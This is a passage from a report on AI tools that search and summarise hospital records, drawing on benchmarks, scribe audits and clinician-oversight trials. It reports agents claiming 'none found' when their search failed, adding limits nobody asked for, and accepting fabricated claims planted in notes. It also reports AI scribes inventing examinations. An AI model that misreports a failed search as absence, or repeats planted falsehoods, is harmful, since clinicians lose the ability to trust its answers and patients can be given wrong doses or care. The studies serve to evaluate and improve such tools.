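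Few of the reasoning failures by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were wrong conclusions like the one about the adrenal glands. More often, the agent left out something the graders required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Most failed actions were orders that the agent described in its note but never placed. A read-only tool, such as ChatGPT's connection to Epic, would leave placing orders to the doctor. The rate at which models misread charts must therefore be considerably lower than PhysicianBench's 54% failure rate.

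Some failures were plain misreadings. Opus 4.6 described a patient as taking no proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 stayed closer to the recorded data and searched more on the tasks where it did better. Liu and colleagues think its advantage came from thoroughness rather than greater medical knowledge.

The score rose by 19 points between GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5, released in April. Models have continued to improve since, and today's best would almost certainly finish more than 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led Vals AI's *MedScribe*, a test of doctors' paperwork, with 91.43% in November 2026. But that is a different kind of work, so the result is only weak evidence of how well Opus 5.5 would search a long chart.

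### Physicians on the same charts

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how doctors would do. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) offers a small comparison. The researchers built 1,268 fictional patients from medical exam questions and fixed each patient's diagnoses before a model wrote the chart, so they know the right answers. They did not add contradictions or charting errors. Ten physicians who tried to tell these charts from real ones were right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

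One task was to list the patient's diagnoses. The score, called F1, combines the share of listed diagnoses that were correct with the share of true diagnoses that were listed, and gives serious conditions more weight. The best of ten models, Kimi 2.5, scored 0.73 out of 1. Seven physicians averaged 0.66 on 13 of the patients, with individual scores from 0.21 to 0.89. On this task, the best model did about as well as the average physician and clearly worse than the best one.

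Even the best model scored only 0.55 on summaries, and Park and colleagues conclude that it missed about half of the relevant findings. Physicians scored 0.05 because they write short summaries and leave most findings out on purpose, while longer lists of findings score higher. The models' figure is a fair measure of completeness, but a more complete summary isn't always more useful.

### The mistakes that recur

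Many of the errors in these tests involve time. One question in EHR-Complex asked how many patients had a certain bowel diagnosis and a kidney test during their first hospital stay, and then a microbiology test during their next. The agent looked for the first stay that met the conditions, even if it was the patient's third or fourth. It counted 771 patients instead of 250. In the same way, a doctor who asks what happened after a patient's first admission could get an answer about the wrong admission. The order of test results also matters. If a model reverses the feverish woman's creatinine results of 1.2 and 2.1, her kidneys will seem to be recovering when they are failing.

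Models also add conditions that aren't in the question. When a question mentioned a "subsequent" admission, one agent counted only admissions within 30 days of discharge, perhaps because hospital statistics often define readmission that way. This limit excluded most of the patients, including everyone with Medicare, but the agent still returned a tidy list of insurance types.

Other errors come from looking in the wrong place. In FHIR-AgentBench, one question was how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output, the fluid from a surgical opening in the abdomen. An agent searched the procedures, found nothing and answered zero, but the record had 68 entries, all filed as observations. Another agent looked for a respiratory rate under the standard LOINC code, but the hospital had used its own code, so the agent reported that nobody had measured it that day. A third missed a prescription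 for famotidine because the drug's name was in a linked resource that it did not open.

These agents reported that the information was absent when they should have reported that their search had not found it. Each search ran as written, as the faulty FHIRPath queries had, so the software gave no error message. A false "none" also gives the doctor no citation to check.

An agent can search with the wrong medical codes even after looking them up. Qiao and colleagues analyzed 3,814 failed attempts, most of which another model had sorted by cause. Wrong medical codes accounted for 29% of Kimi-K2.5's failures and 32% of GPT-4.1's. In one case, the agent looked up the codes for ileus, a stalled bowel, and found several from an older coding system that the hospital had used for years. It then searched with only the newer codes and missed most of the patients.

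A model may also mistake a medication order for a dose the patient received. Suppose a doctor orders vancomycin for the feverish woman at 6 p.m., but her line is blocked and the nurse cannot give it. A model that reads only the order may report that she is already on vancomycin, and the night doctor may wait for the drug to work when she never received it. None of these studies reports how often models make this mistake. PhysicianBench could not measure it because its agents can search for medication orders but have no tool for finding the doses nurses gave.

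Finally, an agent may never open the relevant note, which was the main cause of retrieval failures for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. In the adrenal case, however, Opus had the note and still contradicted it, so better search would not have helped the patient.

### Loading the whole record or searching it

The Finnish results support loading the whole chart when it is short. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of records to 93.8% on the longest quarter. The longer records belonged to different patients, so length may not explain all of the drop. The longest Finnish record was about 27,000 tokens, and Stanford's largest charts are hundreds of times longer.

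Lee and colleagues could not load whole records because the average one, in raw FHIR format, was about 3 million tokens long. Much of that was field names and brackets, so plain text would have been shorter. Even when the agent had retrieved everything it needed to answer a question, it was right less often when it had also retrieved more irrelevant material. Frew and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested FHIRPath queries, as reading the data worked well only when it fitted comfortably in the model's context window.

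Park and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with 100 of their fictional patients. They ran the same three models in three set-ups. In the first, each model got the relevant chart and answered at once. In the second, it got the same chart but worked as an agent, in steps. In the third, it got only a patient number and had up to 40 actions to find things for itself. GPT 5.3 scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

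| Task | Chart supplied, one answer | Chart supplied, agent | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the diagnoses | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Summarize the chart | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Find supporting passages | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Infer the reason for a scan | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Searching was clearly better for listing diagnoses, which are scattered over several hospital stays. The other two models showed the same pattern. For summaries, all three did best when they were given the chart and answered immediately. Some of the agents' low scores came from sessions that ended without a usable answer, which counted as zero, so a better-built agent might narrow the gap. A hospital could reasonably give the model the chart for a summary, use an agent to reconstruct a long history, and use code for anything that involves counting.

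### Why a hospital may see different error rates

The most obvious reason to expect better results in practice is that the models tested are now old. Hospitals can also prepare their software in ways that these researchers deliberately did not. To keep the comparison fair, PhysicianBench gave every model the same simple set of tools and cut off search results at 10,000 characters. A hospital can tell the model which local code it uses for respiratory rate, and with that information the agent that found no measurement would have found one. Clinicians can also ask a follow-up question when an answer looks odd.

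Faulty test questions are a weaker explanation for the models' failures. Qiao and colleagues had experts check 500 of the 954 tasks that none of their strongest models had solved, and the experts found 95% of them sound. If the other 454 were similar, faulty questions among the unsolved tasks would make up only about 1% of the whole test.

There are equally good reasons to expect worse results. The Finnish records contained only material related to breast cancer, so the models did not have to pick it out from decades of other illnesses. EHR-Complex has no free-text notes, which is where doctors usually explain their decisions. Lee and colleagues added hints to some questions, for example that the database lists "SpO2" as oxygen saturation measured by pulse oximetry. PhysicianBench's instructions spell out what to look for, whereas a busy doctor might just ask whether the dose is right. The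 adrenal task, for example, told the agent to consider whether the condition was primary or secondary.

Each of these tests also has an agreed answer, so somebody had to remove or resolve the cases where the chart was ambiguous. Such cases remain in real charts. If the Finnish error rate held in an ordinary clinic, a doctor who looked up 35 facts a day would get about one clinically significant error daily, and it would look as reliable as the other 34 answers.

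## What happens when the record is wrong, old or incomplete

Researchers who test how well models read charts usually assume the charts are correct, but real charts contain many errors. If a doctor entered the wrong drug, a model that reads the entry perfectly will still give a wrong answer and cite the entry as its source.

### Faults that were there before AI

Some faults in patient records are familiar to clinical staff. Many penicillin allergy labels date from a childhood rash that had another cause, and when allergists test patients with these labels, they find that most can take penicillin. A medication list shows what doctors prescribed, so it may include tablets the patient stopped taking months ago and omit those bought without a prescription. Text copied from earlier notes brings old findings into new ones. Records from another hospital may never arrive.

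*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a note written by a person contains, on average, at least one error and four omissions. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by a vendor of AI note-taking software, in which reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of notes written by physicians. Fox, Markham and colleagues caution that the figure is this high partly because of how strict the reviewers' standard was. A doctor may also write down something true that nobody said during the visit, such as a patient's long-standing asthma.

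Both figures concern notes about single visits. They don't cover outdated entries in the lists of allergies, medications and lines, and the antibiotic answer depended heavily on those lists.

### The antibiotic answer from a faulty chart

Suppose the chart of the feverish 78-year-old woman has three faults. Her penicillin allergy label is wrong, because a virus caused the rash. The tool has loaded a creatinine of 0.9 mg/dL from three weeks ago, because this morning's result of 2.1 has not yet reached the data connection. A nurse removed her central line four days ago, but nobody closed the entry, so the flowsheet still shows the line in place, on its twelfth day.

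The old creatinine gives a clearance of about 49 mL/min instead of 21. That puts her in the dosing band for 30 to 60, so the model recommends 2 g of cefepime every 12 hours. This is double the drug label's dose for her real clearance, which is 2 g once a day. A week of the doubled dose could cause confusion or seizures. The answer looks normal because the arithmetic is right, a creatinine of 0.9 is a normal value, and the citation opens a genuine laboratory result.

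Replacing the old value with this morning's fixes most of the problem, but the formula also assumes a steady creatinine. If her kidneys had stopped filtering at breakfast, her creatinine at noon would be barely higher than yesterday's, and the formula would still give roughly yesterday's clearance. During recovery, creatinine stays high for a while after the kidneys start working again, so the formula underestimates the clearance and the patient may get too little antibiotic. Readers can't see this problem if an answer gives one clearance figure without the dates of the creatinine results and whether they are rising or falling.

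The mistaken allergy label could harm her indirectly. A cautious model might avoid cefepime and suggest an unrelated antibiotic. If it chose trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, that drug would strengthen the effect of her warfarin and raise her risk of bleeding. A better recommendation would be to find out what the rash was, which is sound advice whether or not the label is right.

Because of the line entry, the answer lists the catheter as a likely source of the fever, recommends removing it and adds vancomycin to cover resistant staphylococci. Whoever goes to remove the catheter will immediately see that it is already gone. The problem with the vancomycin is easier to miss, and the model would calculate the dose from the same wrong clearance. The old line still matters a little, since an infected catheter can leave bacteria in the blood after it comes out. The model therefore needs the date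 the line was removed, four days ago, which the flowsheet does not show.

Some of these faults are easier to detect from the chart than others. The creatinine result has a date, which a model or a simple rule can check. The line entry conflicts with the nurse's note about removing the line, if she wrote one and the software retrieved it. But the chart may contain nothing that contradicts the allergy label. Unless the patient has taken a penicillin since, someone has to ask her about the rash or test her.

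### False statements planted in notes

Several experiments have tested whether models reject false statements that medical knowledge alone should expose. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes one published in February 2026, in which researchers added a single fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by physicians, and sent more than a million prompts to nine models. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, said the way a claim was written mattered more to these models than whether it was correct. Mount Sinai's account does not report how often the models accepted false claims.

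In an earlier experiment, an overlapping team measured how often models repeated or elaborated on fabricated details embedded in prompts (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*). According to Medical Economics (2025), the six models tested accepted invented diseases, lab values or clinical signs in up to 83% of 300 simulated cases. A secondhand summary by the software vendor Respan gives an average of 65.9% across the models, and 44.2% when the prompt included a one-line warning. It adds that in a follow-up on the same cases, GPT-5 accepted the false detail 65% of the time and the older GPT-4o 53%. Today's models are newer than both, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be better at rejecting false details.

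A connected tool might do better than these rates suggest. Someone who types in a case description expects the model to accept it, and the model has nothing to compare it with. A model with the whole chart could detect that no laboratory ever ran the invented test. But contradictory evidence doesn't always help. When Restrepo and colleagues paired a chest X-ray with text from a patient who had the opposite result, GPT-5's answer matched the text almost every time.

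Instructions meant to prevent hallucinations could also make a model less likely to flag errors in the record. A model that strictly followed ChatEHR's rule against adding general medical knowledge would have no basis for flagging the cold milk.

### Questions about events that are not in the record

A doctor may also ask about something that the record does not contain. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tests this with 5,486 pairs of questions on a hospital database of 365,000 patients. Each pair has an answerable question and a "noise" version that refers to an event or measurement the data can't confirm. In one case, the correct response was an empty result because the patient had received no insulin after a particular test. Average success among the commercial and large open models fell from 62.2% on the answerable questions to 37.9% on the noise versions, where many models gave a plausible answer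 despite the missing data.

Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatientFlowSynth* that the noise versions of *EHR-RobustGym* change the question but not the database. *EHR-RobustGym* therefore measures how models handle a mistaken assumption by the person asking, which is only part of the problem. A model cannot distinguish a question about an insulin dose that nobody gave from one about a dose that an ambulance crew gave but nobody recorded. The safe answer to both is that the record contains no such dose, which leaves open whether the patient received one.

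### PatientFlowSynth

Cuturrufo and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health AI, kept the question the same and changed the chart. They generated 225 synthetic patients and built 18,000 tasks around them. In each task an agent searches one patient's FHIR record, labels one or two claims and cites the records behind its labels. It has four labels to choose from:

- **Supported.** For the claim that a patient received a vaccine at a certain visit, the chart has an immunization record marked "completed".
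- **Refuted.** The record for that vaccine is marked "not-done".
- **Insufficient evidence.** The chart has no record that settles the claim.
- **Conflicting evidence.** The chart has both a "completed" and a "not-done" record for the same event.

Doctors need these distinctions all the time. A laboratory result that someone marked "entered in error", for example, isn't a negative result.

The main experiment tested how one sentence of guidance affected GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. The questions asked about a patient's most recent "completed" visit, but FHIR marks such a visit "finished". In half of the runs, the question included a sentence explaining this. For full success, the agent had to get every label right, cite exactly the right records and search completely wherever the task required it. The guidance raised full success from 40.7% to 51.3% of 3,600 runs. But in the 900 runs whose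 correct label was "insufficient evidence", the share of correct labels fell from 49.2% to 29.3%.

It seems strange that helping an agent find the right visit would make it worse at recognizing missing evidence. Figures elsewhere in the paper explain most of the drop:

| Runs where the evidence was insufficient | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Agent found the visit | 661 of 900 | 900 of 900 |
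| Correct label, all runs | 443 of 900 | 264 of 900 |
| Correct label when it found the visit | 208 of 661 | 264 of 900 |
| Correct label when it did not | 235 of 239 | no such runs |

An agent that searches for a visit with the status "completed" finds nothing, because no FHIR visit has that status, so it reports insufficient evidence. In these runs that label happened to be correct, and the agent scored 98% on charts where it had never found the relevant visit. With the guidance, it found the visit every time but then had to interpret the attached records, such as an unconfirmed diagnosis or a hemoglobin test with no value, and it usually chose the wrong label. Of the 226 labels that went from right to wrong, 169 became "supported".

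The guidance probably did not make the agent worse at interpreting records. The agent was already weak at this, but the failed searches had hidden it. In the pairs of runs where it found the visit both times, the share of correct labels changed by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

The same thing can happen when a doctor asks whether the feverish patient has ever taken a cephalosporin. The agent answers "not documented" whether it checked every prescription or searched under the wrong code. A hospital that tests its tool mostly on questions whose answer is "none" could give a high score to a tool whose search is broken. To avoid this, Cuturrufo and colleagues recommend scoring retrieval, labels and citations separately. A tool could also show the doctor which kinds of records it searched and what dates it covered.

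The guidance helped some models more than others. On a new set of patients, it raised the full success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, from 35.9% to 80.4%, though this model too became worse at recognizing insufficient evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 65% with or without the guidance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 20%.

The models did much better with more complete instructions. In another test, on edited versions of 74 real, de-identified records, the researchers gave Luna and Terra the full rules for which statuses support or refute a claim. Full success rose from about 63% to 97% for Luna and 99% for Terra. The two models together had recognized insufficient evidence in only one of 296 runs without the rules, but did so in all 296 with them. The researchers also used these rules to score the answers, so the result shows that the models can follow written rules. Each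 hospital would still have to write rules that fit its own data.

Incomplete rules can do harm. One note listed the statuses that make a laboratory result usable but left out the requirement that the result have a value and the rules for handling cancelled or conflicting results. With this note, Luna labeled unsupported claims "supported" in 15 of 32 cases where evidence was missing, compared with three of 32 with an irrelevant note of the same length.

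### When AI writes the notes

Models now write part of the record that other models read. The most familiar example is AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the Canadian province approved 20 scribe vendors. The province's purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals reviewed the resulting notes.

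All 20 products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, including a statement that the doctor had found no masses and a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six did so in both.

Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points used to score vendors, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 159. With no minimum score for accuracy, a vendor could have scored zero and still won approval. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

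Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the report evaluated scribes from 2024 and did not look at current use, and said that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, said the errors happened in testing and not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Both points are fair, and two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the test may also have made the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

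Newer scribes still make such mistakes. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, mostly in August 2026, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. The failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities and physical examinations that never took place. Two products recorded examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given even though the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

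None of the three scribes had access to patient records. A connected scribe could have filled in the patient's identity and the date from the chart, and excluding those kinds of errors lowers the rate to 24.8%. The count also depends heavily on what reviewers treat as a failure. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of a sample of the same notes had at least one failure.

AI-written notes are not clearly worse than those doctors write. Asgari and colleagues had doctors compare 450 model-written notes, sentence by sentence, with transcripts of the consultations. The doctors classed 1.47% of the sentences as hallucinations, and 44% of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about one serious hallucination for every five notes. The models also left out nearly four relevant statements per note, close to the estimated four for human authors. But in the vendor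 study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits.

#### What the next model does with them

An AI-written note can mislead the next reader by including an invented examination or by presenting a diagnosis as more likely than the doctor thought. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) call the second error a diagnostic overcall in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*. They describe a doctor who mentions cancer recurrence only because the patient keeps asking about it, and writes that it is unlikely. An AI-written note might list recurrence as a possibility that the doctor is considering.

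To see whether overcalls spread, they took real hospital records from before the age of AI notes and had one model reword a passage in each. Then they made a second version of the passage, which also mentioned a diagnosis found nowhere in the record as possible or not yet ruled out. Other models summarized the hospital stay from each version. This table gives the share of cases in which the planted diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record:

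| Model writing the summary | Diagnosis common with the patient's main illness | Diagnosis rare with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The summaries almost always kept the planted diagnosis as a possibility rather than a confirmed one. In a sense the models were following their instructions, which were to keep uncertain findings uncertain. The two Gemma models that repeated the diagnosis most often also wrote the summaries rated most accurate on the original records. Better models may therefore pass on more of these errors because they leave out less of the chart. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those would miss the problem.

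A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and considered 14 to be real overcalls, because most of the others were reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 appeared in the summary. In five of those seven cases, the clinician thought the summary was likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

AI-written text can also do harm without adding anything false. When AI summaries of earlier notes made up half of a record, the next summary scored nearly half a point lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the extra text was boilerplate or copied from earlier notes. Having a model reword the copied notes made almost no difference, so the drop came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The effect was small, about half as large on the paper's main measure as the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model.

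Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci tested only models with downloadable weights, used artificial AI text, and ran only one round of reading and writing. In a hospital, a summary that mentions a possible recurrence goes into the chart, where the next model may read it as further evidence. Nobody yet knows whether such errors build up or doctors delete them.

### Models as error detectors

Models can find mistakes in a record as well as repeat them. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) tested models on medical notes that contained errors. The models reliably caught simple mistakes within a short statement and often handled wrong drugs and doses well, but they often missed errors that a reader could recognize only by connecting several sentences or a series of lab results. An outdated creatinine of 0.9 is this kind of error, because a reader would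 recognize it only by comparing it with the newer result of 2.1.

The models also raised false alarms, especially about general statements and template text in long notes, and sometimes "corrected" sentences that were right. Their overall misclassification rate was 32.9% when the prompt included ten worked examples, and 29.6% when software chose examples to suit each note. Current models are probably better, but doctors would soon ignore a tool that was wrong this often.

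Checking is much easier when the model has a reliable source to compare the text with. Fox and colleagues gave AI reviewers the full transcript of each visit and told them to reject any suspected error they could reasonably explain away. A physician on the team agreed with 20 of 21 sampled errors that remained, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. The strict standard probably also excluded some real errors, since the physician thought nine of the rejected candidates were genuine. In a study they cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

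Such a checker finds errors only in the summary. To find errors in the chart, a model has to compare its entries. The PatientFlowSynth results suggest that models can do this given clear rules and the right records, because conflicting entries were among the cases that Luna and Terra labeled almost perfectly with the full rules.

For the feverish patient, a hospital could have its tool show the date of every creatinine result it uses and refuse to calculate a dose from one that is three weeks old. The tool could also search for a removal note whenever the chart lists a line, and for later penicillin or cephalosporin doses whenever it lists a penicillin allergy. If she had taken amoxicillin without trouble two years ago, the tool could flag the allergy label as probably wrong. If she has avoided penicillins ever since the rash, every note will repeat the allergy and a search will find nothing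 to contradict it, so the tool can help most by prompting someone to ask her what happened.

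## Whether clinicians catch the errors

Stanford, Duke, Saint-Luc and OpenAI all leave the final check to the clinician who asked the question. That clinician has to suspect a mistake in an answer that is usually right, then find the evidence in the chart. Physicians rated about 2% of ChatGPT's chart-based medication reviews unsafe, so a doctor can read dozens of safe ones in a row and get little practice in questioning them.

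### The Scout trial

Gao and colleagues tested how Duke staff worked with Scout, the hospital's chart-searching agent. They recruited 20 people from seven specialties, including physicians, trainees, nurse practitioners and transplant coordinators. Each person worked through ten patients' charts in randomized order, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. This crossover design let the researchers compare each participant's work with and without the tool. One task was to prepare a patient's case for a tumor board, a meeting of cancer specialists. When participants used Scout, they had to verify their work, either in Scout or in the chart.

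A typical task took 9.67 minutes without Scout and 6.03 with it, including the wait for the model's answers. Average workload, which participants rated on a standard questionnaire from 0 to 100, also fell from 32.8 to 24.1, mainly because they reported less effort and mental demand; frustration barely changed.

Senior physicians then scored all 200 results from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones had involved Scout. Gao and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, meaning that they aimed to show that Scout did not lower quality by more than a small margin, not that it improved quality. They set the margin in advance at half a point. On their accuracy scale, an 8 means no clinically significant errors and a 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance, so the margin is half the distance between the two. For Scout to pass, the entire plausible range for the difference (the 95% confidence interval)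 had to lie above −0.5.

| Score out of 10 | Record alone | With Scout | Difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.08 | 8.28 | +0.20 (−0.20 to 0.61) |
| Completeness | 7.39 | 8.23 | +0.84 (0.44 to 1.24) |
| Relevance | 8.50 | 8.55 | +0.05 (−0.33 to 0.43) |

Scout passed on every measure, and completeness improved. It had been the weakest score when staff worked without Scout, so people who search charts by hand also leave things out.

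The trial was small, with only two participants in five of the seven specialties. In each specialty, one physician both wrote the tasks and graded the results. Averages can also obscure rare but serious errors. An error that happens once in 300 tasks would probably not appear among 100 results produced with Scout.

A more basic limit is that the graders saw only the finished work. When a result was accurate, they could not tell whether Scout had made no mistakes or the participant had fixed them.

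Participants were less confident in their own work when they used Scout. They rated their performance about five points worse on the 100-point scale, although the graders thought the work was at least as good. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find a fact in the chart themselves become familiar with the source, and they think the gap might narrow with experience. Some doubt is useful when a person's job has changed from finding facts to checking them. That doubt could fade because people have learned where Scout is reliable, which would be good, or because they have stopped checking its work.

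### Counting mistakes with a second model

Shah and colleagues at Stanford counted the errors in 719 summaries that ChatEHR wrote in everyday use. The summaries came from a tenth of the conversations clinicians had with it between September 9 and December 1, 2025. They averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each, of which 0.73 were hallucinations (claims about things found nowhere in the record) and 1.60 were inaccuracies (claims that contradict the record). Half of the summaries had one unsupported claim or none. During the pilot in July, the average was 2.49.

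Checking 719 summaries by hand against charts of that size would take far too long, so a second model does it. Software first cuts each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it uses embeddings to find up to 200 pieces of the record with the closest meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then checks whether those pieces support every clinically relevant fact. If a fact is unsupported, the model labels it a hallucination or an inaccuracy and rates the worst harm the unedited summary could do.

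Suppose a summary says the feverish patient's creatinine rose from 1.2 to 2.1 in two days. The claim passes if the search finds both results, but if it finds only the later one, Gemini has no evidence of a rise and may count a true statement as a hallucination. The two hundred pieces the search returns total about 25,000 tokens, little more than a thousandth of Stanford's longest charts, so it could easily miss relevant results for the sickest patients.

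Duke used almost the same instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and then had people check the verdicts for five patients. GPT-4.1 had flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but the reviewers found support in the chart for 11 of the 17. In some cases it had missed evidence that Scout cited correctly, and in others it had flagged a rewording of a true statement. In one verdict, it labeled a patient's gum disease unverifiable and then confirmed it from the problem list. Two more flagged claims were true but uncited, which leaves four actual mistakes, about 2% of all the claims. The reviewers also agreed with GPT-4.1 on all 170 claims it had passed, so its only errors in this sample were flagging claims it should have passed.

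If the same share of Stanford's flags were false alarms, the average ChatEHR summary would have about 0.8 unsupported claims instead of 2.33. This estimate is based on only 17 flagged claims, so anything from about 0.4 to 1.4 is plausible, and Gemini may be a better or worse judge than GPT-4.1. Shah and colleagues classified errors by hand but do not give a false-alarm rate. Neither the 0.8 nor the 2.33 includes omissions, which this method cannot detect.

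### What clinicians report

About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback on its answers, and a third of that feedback was negative. At Duke, pilot users rated 277 of Scout's 6,641 answers, or 4.2%, and gave 62.5% of those a four or five out of five.

Hospitals can't rely on feedback this sparse to catch errors. Judging from Stanford's sample, clinicians asked ChatEHR for about 7,100 summaries in those twelve weeks. Even at 0.8 unsupported claims per summary, that is more than 5,000 unsupported claims, while perhaps 50 people sent feedback of any kind. A doctor who notices a mistake may ignore it without reporting it, so a lack of feedback doesn't prove that she missed it.

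Before getting access, ChatEHR's users watched a training video that stressed verifying answers. Shah and colleagues still warn that "verification behaviors may erode" as people get used to AI-written text. They want hospitals to track how often users open the source documents, which would be a much more direct measure of whether they check the answers.

In August 2025, Stanford began a ten-week pilot of MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the part of the discharge summary describing the patient's hospital stay. Eleven physicians on a 24-bed unit received new drafts every morning and could ignore them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that they used the drafts for 57% of discharges. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to both that article and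 Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*. Omissions had also been the most common complaint in Saint-Luc's pilot.

The physicians rated 88 drafts as having no potential for harm, even unedited, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford University also counts 21 with potential for mild harm, which brings the total to 110, so either the categories overlap or one of the figures is wrong.) The draft rated likely to cause moderate harm mentioned the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated condition. The patient's next doctor could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

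The pilot also gives a reason to be cautious about clinicians' reports of their own work. More than 65% thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes per summary, but the average saving in the record system's logs was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant. The physicians did feel less exhausted, probably because revising a draft takes less effort than writing one. If they can misjudge the time saved by so much, they may also misjudge how thoroughly they check the drafts.

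### Why omissions slip through

A doctor who suspects a hallucination or an inaccuracy can check the statement against the source it cites. An omission has no citation to check, so she would have to read the whole chart to be confident that nothing is missing, which is the task she gave the model.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, makes the same point about draft visit notes, where the reviewer has to notice what is missing. People are much better at catching errors they can see. The review cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

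The MedAgentBrief researchers were less worried. In a passage TechTarget quotes, they write that the omissions were "identifiable during physician review" and did not change immediate decisions. Many concerned plans for stable chronic conditions, or details the draft had mentioned but not emphasized enough. But the 25% includes only omissions that a physician noticed, so it is a minimum. The physicians were also reviewing drafts about their own patients.

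A doctor who barely knows the patient is less able to catch errors in a summary, but she also gains the most from one. April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician who co-wrote the study, found the drafts especially helpful for complex patients she met shortly before discharge. One draft mentioned a patient's anemia, which the primary care team needed to know about. Liang said she had not been "fully aware" of some of what the drafts highlighted. If that draft had left out the anemia, she might well have left it out of her own summary too.

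A partial remedy is to decide in advance what a summary must contain. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) did this for heart failure in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. Clinical experts listed the details that matter in that disease, and the model filled in each part of the list from the patient's notes. An empty heading shows the reader that a detail may be missing. The method can't help with a fact that nobody thought to list, such as the old outside diagnosis that ChatEHR found for Stanford's pathologists.

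### How often physicians go back to the chart

Verma and colleagues also measured how physicians used the summaries. Eight physicians reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure. They alternated between using the chart alone and using the chart with a summary that ended with references to the source notes.

When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The figure was 82.7% for heart procedures but only 27.6% for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Physicians may have looked beyond the summary more often for those drugs because a mistake could hurt the patient directly.

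This lowered their accuracy little, if at all. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with access to a summary and 88.1% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They were right 88.0% of the time when they actually used the summary and 86.4% when they relied on the chart. The study shows that trusting a mostly accurate summary is safe. But the researchers had not planted any errors, so they did not test what happens with a bad summary. A few physicians did find inaccuracies or gaps, and trusted the summaries less afterward.

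Access to a summary did not make the physicians significantly faster overall, but those who relied on it for more of the questions finished sooner. Part of the time such tools save therefore seems to come from not opening the chart. A hospital that asks its staff to check every claim should expect to save less time.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To measure it, researchers need to know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves.

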